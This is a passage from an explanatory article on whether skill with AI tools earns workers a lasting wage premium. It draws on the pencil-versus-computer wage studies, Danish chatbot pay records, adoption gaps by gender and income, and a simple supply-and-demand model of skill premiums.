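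The premium did not fall between 1984 and 1989, although the number of computer users grew rapidly. Krueger attributed this to demand for computer skills growing at least as fast as supply. He expected the premium to fall eventually, as schools taught more children to use computers.

### The same premium for pencils

*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) made the same kind of comparison using three German surveys, which also covered other tools. Each survey had slightly fewer than 30,000 respondents, according to their 1996 working paper.

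| What people used or did at work | Approximate difference in pay |
|---|---|
| Computer | +11 to 17% |
| Telephone | +12 to 14% |
| Pen, pencil or other writing material | +11 to 13% |
| Calculator | +9 to 13% |
| Sitting most of the time | +10% |
| Hand tools such as hammers | −10% |

People who use pencils, telephones and chairs at work tend to have office jobs, which pay better, and the same could be true of people who use computers. Giving a bricklayer a pencil would be unlikely to raise his pay by 12 per cent. Within narrowly defined occupations, pay differences of 4 to 7 per cent remained between workers who used the various office tools and those who didn't. DiNardo and Pischke imagine a researcher who is mistakenly given data on pencils instead of computers, and doubt that the researcher would notice from the wage results.

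The 1979 survey also asked whether people knew how to use computers. About two-thirds of those who did had no computer at work, yet they earned some 14 per cent more than other workers. Employers have no reason to pay for a skill that nobody uses, so these workers may have been paid for something else they offered, such as initiative. Managers at German firms without generative AI preferred applicants with prompting skill, perhaps because they saw it as a sign of similar qualities.

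These results don't prove that computer skills were worthless. Using a pencil at work may only be a sign of having an office job, while using a computer may be a sign of that and also make the person more productive. But according to Spitz-Oener's *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (2007), the pencil result "effectively" halted research on the subject.

Following the same people over time is a better test, because their talents and schooling mostly stay the same. In French data that DiNardo and Pischke describe, computer users earned 7 per cent more than non-users, but people who started using a computer gained less than 1 per cent. A British study found that about two-thirds of the premium remained in this kind of test. But everyone in it was the same age, so it couldn't separate the effect of computers from the faster pay growth that skilled people usually get early in their careers.

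Each of these tests has a counterpart for AI:

| Test | Result for computers | What it can show about AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people with and without the skill | Premium of 10 to 15% | Whether the skill and higher pay go together |
| Repeat the comparison with an ordinary tool | Similar premium for pencils | Whether the comparison mostly picks out better jobs |
| Separate knowing from using | Mostly a premium for knowing in Germany, but not in a US sample of young workers | Whether pay goes with the use of AI or with the kind of person who learns it |
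| Follow the same people | Under 1% in France, much more in Britain | Whether pay rises after someone starts using AI |

The advertised premiums for AI skills come from comparing job adverts that mention those skills with adverts that don't. Researchers could make the same comparison for a more ordinary skill, which might be the ability to use video calls. If adverts that mention video calls also offered 4 per cent more than others at the same firm, the 4 per cent premium for skills in using AI would be much weaker evidence that those skills themselves raise pay.

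### Danish pay records

The best evidence so far of the fourth kind comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including journalism, marketing, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to monthly pay records up to December 2024.

Chatbot users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent if it didn't, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT existed. The estimated effect of chatbots is therefore the change in the pay gap. If users earned 4 per cent more in 2022 and still earned 4 per cent more in 2024, the estimated effect is zero.

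Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no average effect on pay, and their estimates rule out an effect of more than 2 per cent. They also found no detectable gain among people who used chatbots every day, said they saved over an hour a day, or had started within a year of ChatGPT's release. Software developers and marketers, whose employers can adjust individual pay fairly freely, gained no more than teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. The estimates for single occupations are less precise.

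Few people thought that chatbots had changed their pay. When asked directly, 97.7 per cent of users said there had been no effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard consider several reasons why saving time might not raise pay. Some people may overestimate how much time they save. Others may accept the same pay because the work has become easier or more interesting. And 85 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks, which could be useful to the employer without justifying a rise.

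The study measures chatbot use rather than skill, and its records end before agents became common. Even so, a large early pay premium for working with chatbots should have been at least partly visible in daily users' earnings.

The one sign of a gain was among chatbot users who had changed occupation, whose earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbot users were also more likely to have made such a change. Most of the faster growth can't be attributed to AI, because people often change occupation for better pay, and the comparison group included people who hadn't changed. Moving into better-paid occupations accounted for about 3 of the 12 points. Still, AI could help someone qualify for a better job even if it never raises their pay in their present one.

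### When demand for a skill outruns supply

In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain changes in the pay of American graduates by comparing how fast demand for educated workers and the supply of them grow. New technology raises demand, and schools and universities raise supply. The pay gap between graduates and other workers widens when demand grows faster and narrows when supply does.

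A common version of the formula is

ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

Here w_S and w_U are the pay of workers with and without the skill, S and U are their numbers, and D measures demand for the skill. σ measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If σ is 2 and demand stays the same, doubling the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers lowers their relative pay by 29 per cent, which is more than enough to eliminate a 20 per cent premium. For the copywriters, σ is infinite because six ordinary writers can always replace five skilled ones, so the pay gap between them never changes and only prices fall.

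US data broadly fit this account. Krueger notes that the pay premium for graduates over people who had only finished high school rose from 38 per cent in 1979 to 55 per cent in 1989. Computers may explain 30 to 50 per cent of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970, according to a study by Autor, Katz and Krueger summarised in NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* So computers may have raised graduates' pay even if knowing how to use one earned little by itself. The graduate premium has been largely flat since the early 2000s, and a 2025 study described by the FII Institute (2026) attributes this partly to demand growing more slowly relative to supply.

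A shortage of graduates can last for decades because each one takes years to educate. People can learn the basic habits of prompting in an afternoon, so supply should catch up with demand far sooner, though a pay premium for the judgement behind those habits could last.

In *Learning by Doing* (2015), the economist James Bessen suggests that pay might rise late because workers can't easily prove they have a skill, or take it elsewhere, until it is standardised. Weavers in nineteenth-century textile mills needed months of practice to work efficiently with power looms, yet their pay increased little for decades. It rose once mills used similar machines and methods, which made an experienced weaver worth about as much to a competitor.

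Prompting may be at that early stage, with firms using different tools and no agreement on what a good user can do. In that case, the Danish results came too soon, and pay could rise once employers can test for the skill. But weaving took months to learn even after it was standardised. If a standard course can teach people to prompt in a day, the skill would become common as soon as employers could test for it.

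Bessen's account of graphic designers may be closer to the situation of creative workers today. Designers had to move from print to the web and then to phones, and their tools kept changing. Typical pay hardly grew, but it rose much more for the best-paid designers, many of whom had taught themselves each new technology. If AI models keep changing every few months, a few people who learn quickly may earn more for a long time, even though no single thing they learn stays valuable.

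### Who uses AI, and who doesn't

People can only build skill with AI by using it, and in the first years some groups used it much more than others. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danes in the same 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024 for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), and found that 41 per cent had used ChatGPT for work.

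Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have done so. The gap was still 12 points between men and women at the same workplace who did similar tasks and had similar experience and pay. The likelihood of use fell by 0.7 points with each additional year of age.

People who had earned more before ChatGPT came out were also more likely to have used it, but the link was weak. After adjusting for age, experience, wealth and gender, someone who had earned 10 per cent more was less than 1 percentage point more likely to have used it. Years of schooling made no difference within these occupations.

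Many of those who didn't use ChatGPT knew that it could help them. Of the workers who thought it could halve the time a task took, only about 23 per cent planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Telling a randomly chosen group how much time they could save didn't increase their use of ChatGPT. Workers mostly said that employers' restrictions and a need for training kept them from using it.

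Employers can remove both obstacles, and by late 2024 many were doing so. In the later Danish survey, 41 per cent of workers whose employer did nothing to promote chatbots had used one, compared with 93 per cent of those whose employer encouraged chatbots, provided one and offered training. The gap in use between men and women was about 13 points, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, and employer training reduced it. The two surveys asked about different tools, so the fall from 16 points in the earlier survey may not be real.

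American figures show wider differences by income and education. According to Census Bureau data in AEI's *Who Benefits from AI?*, 53 per cent of AI users who earn more than $150,000 say AI makes them more productive, compared with 30 per cent of those who earn less than $25,000. The figure is 52 per cent for people with a bachelor's degree and 31 per cent for those with only a high school diploma. Much of the difference probably reflects the jobs people do, since a chatbot is more useful to a lawyer than to a cleaner.

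Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* reports that occupations in which people use Claude to support their own work tend to pay more than those in which they use it to automate tasks. Yet in Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 regular users, the people who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their future pay. Because the survey measured only expectations, it can't show whether their optimism is justified.

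Opportunities to learn are also unequal. In ZipRecruiter's survey of 1,500 US workers in January 2026, only 19 per cent said their employer had given them extensive AI training, and 47.5 per cent were learning entirely in their own time, which favours people with time to spare. By contrast, agencies paid for the temporary secretaries' computer training.

Others still have plenty of room to catch up. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a representative survey of US workers, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

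### Do early users pull ahead for good?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* predicts that the skill gap will become a lasting pay gap. The article describes "AI fluency" as a new form of economic inequality and calls the advantage of experienced Claude users "a skills gap hardening into a class gap in real time". Its main evidence is Anthropic's finding that these users succeed slightly more often. That difference may partly reflect who signed up early and who gave up. The article acknowledges this problem but adds that the finding matches its authors' own experience.

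Even if practice caused the whole difference, it needn't last. Suppose that practice can raise a person's success rate by 10 points in total, and that the part still to be gained after *t* months is 10 × e^(−t/6). One person starts a year before another:

| Months since the second person started | Lead of the first person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 points |
| 6 | 3.2 points |
| 12 | 1.2 points |
| 24 | 0.2 points |

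The lead almost disappears because both people approach the same limit. If they kept improving at a steady rate, the first person would stay a year ahead forever. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that the effect gets stronger the longer people use Claude. If the effect comes from learning, this shows that the users Anthropic studied were still learning, but not that latecomers will learn more slowly.

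The training experiments suggest that latecomers can pick up the basic habits quickly, and new models make some of what early users learned unnecessary. But people can only catch up if they start using AI, and Axios reports that a usage gap between countries persisted from Anthropic's January report to its March report.

An early lead in skill could still affect pay after others catch up. Someone who gets a better job in 2025 because they know how to use AI may still have that job in 2035, when everyone else knows too. Degrees seem to work partly like this. Deming, cited in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), found that American graduates earn 27 per cent more than other workers at age 25 but 60 per cent more at 55, largely because more of them move into professions where pay keeps rising with experience.

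The Danes who moved into better-paid occupations could be an early case of the same thing. But Danes who took up ChatGPT within its first year had gained nothing measurable by the end of 2024, and a class divide would eventually have to appear in earnings. Humlum told PsyPost that the early gaps in adoption could narrow or widen, and that whether early users gain in the long run was a question for future research.

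### Three possible outcomes

What happens to pay depends mainly on how hard the skill is to learn and whether it keeps making a difference to the work.

| Outcome | Conditions | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasting premium** | The skill takes years to learn, software can't replace it, and competing employers can recognise it | People's pay rises after they acquire the skill and stays higher as more people use AI. Employers try to hire skilled users away from each other |
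| **Basic requirement** | The skill makes a real difference, but nearly everyone can learn it | Those who have it earn about what the job always paid. Those who lack it get fewer interviews, lower pay or slower promotion |
| **Irrelevance** | Models do equally well with careless instructions, or the remaining differences are too small to matter | Employers hire and pay people the same with or without it, and adverts stop mentioning it |

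Whether a skill gap becomes a lasting pay gap may differ between parts of the same job. Knowing that adding "trending on artstation" to a prompt improves a picture no longer matters. Giving a model the price, deadline and limits of a task does matter, but people can learn it quickly, so it looks more like a basic requirement. The German managers' choices fit this, since nearly all of the small premium they would pay was for intermediate rather than low skill. Directing 64 agents through a rewrite of half a million lines of code could earn a lasting premium, though much of that would be for Sumner's knowledge of programming.

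In the Danish data, non-users' pay kept pace with users' pay, which doesn't fit a large premium for users or show a penalty for non-users. A penalty might take longer to appear, because employers can't easily demand a skill that many of their staff still lack.

A basic requirement will be easy to mistake for a lasting premium. Among the copywriters, the pay gap is 20 per cent whether five of them have the skill or 95 do, so a researcher who compared only those with the skill and those without it would report the same premium both times. To tell the two situations apart, the researcher would also need to know what copywriters earned before the skill existed, and how pay had changed since then in similar work that AI hardly affects.
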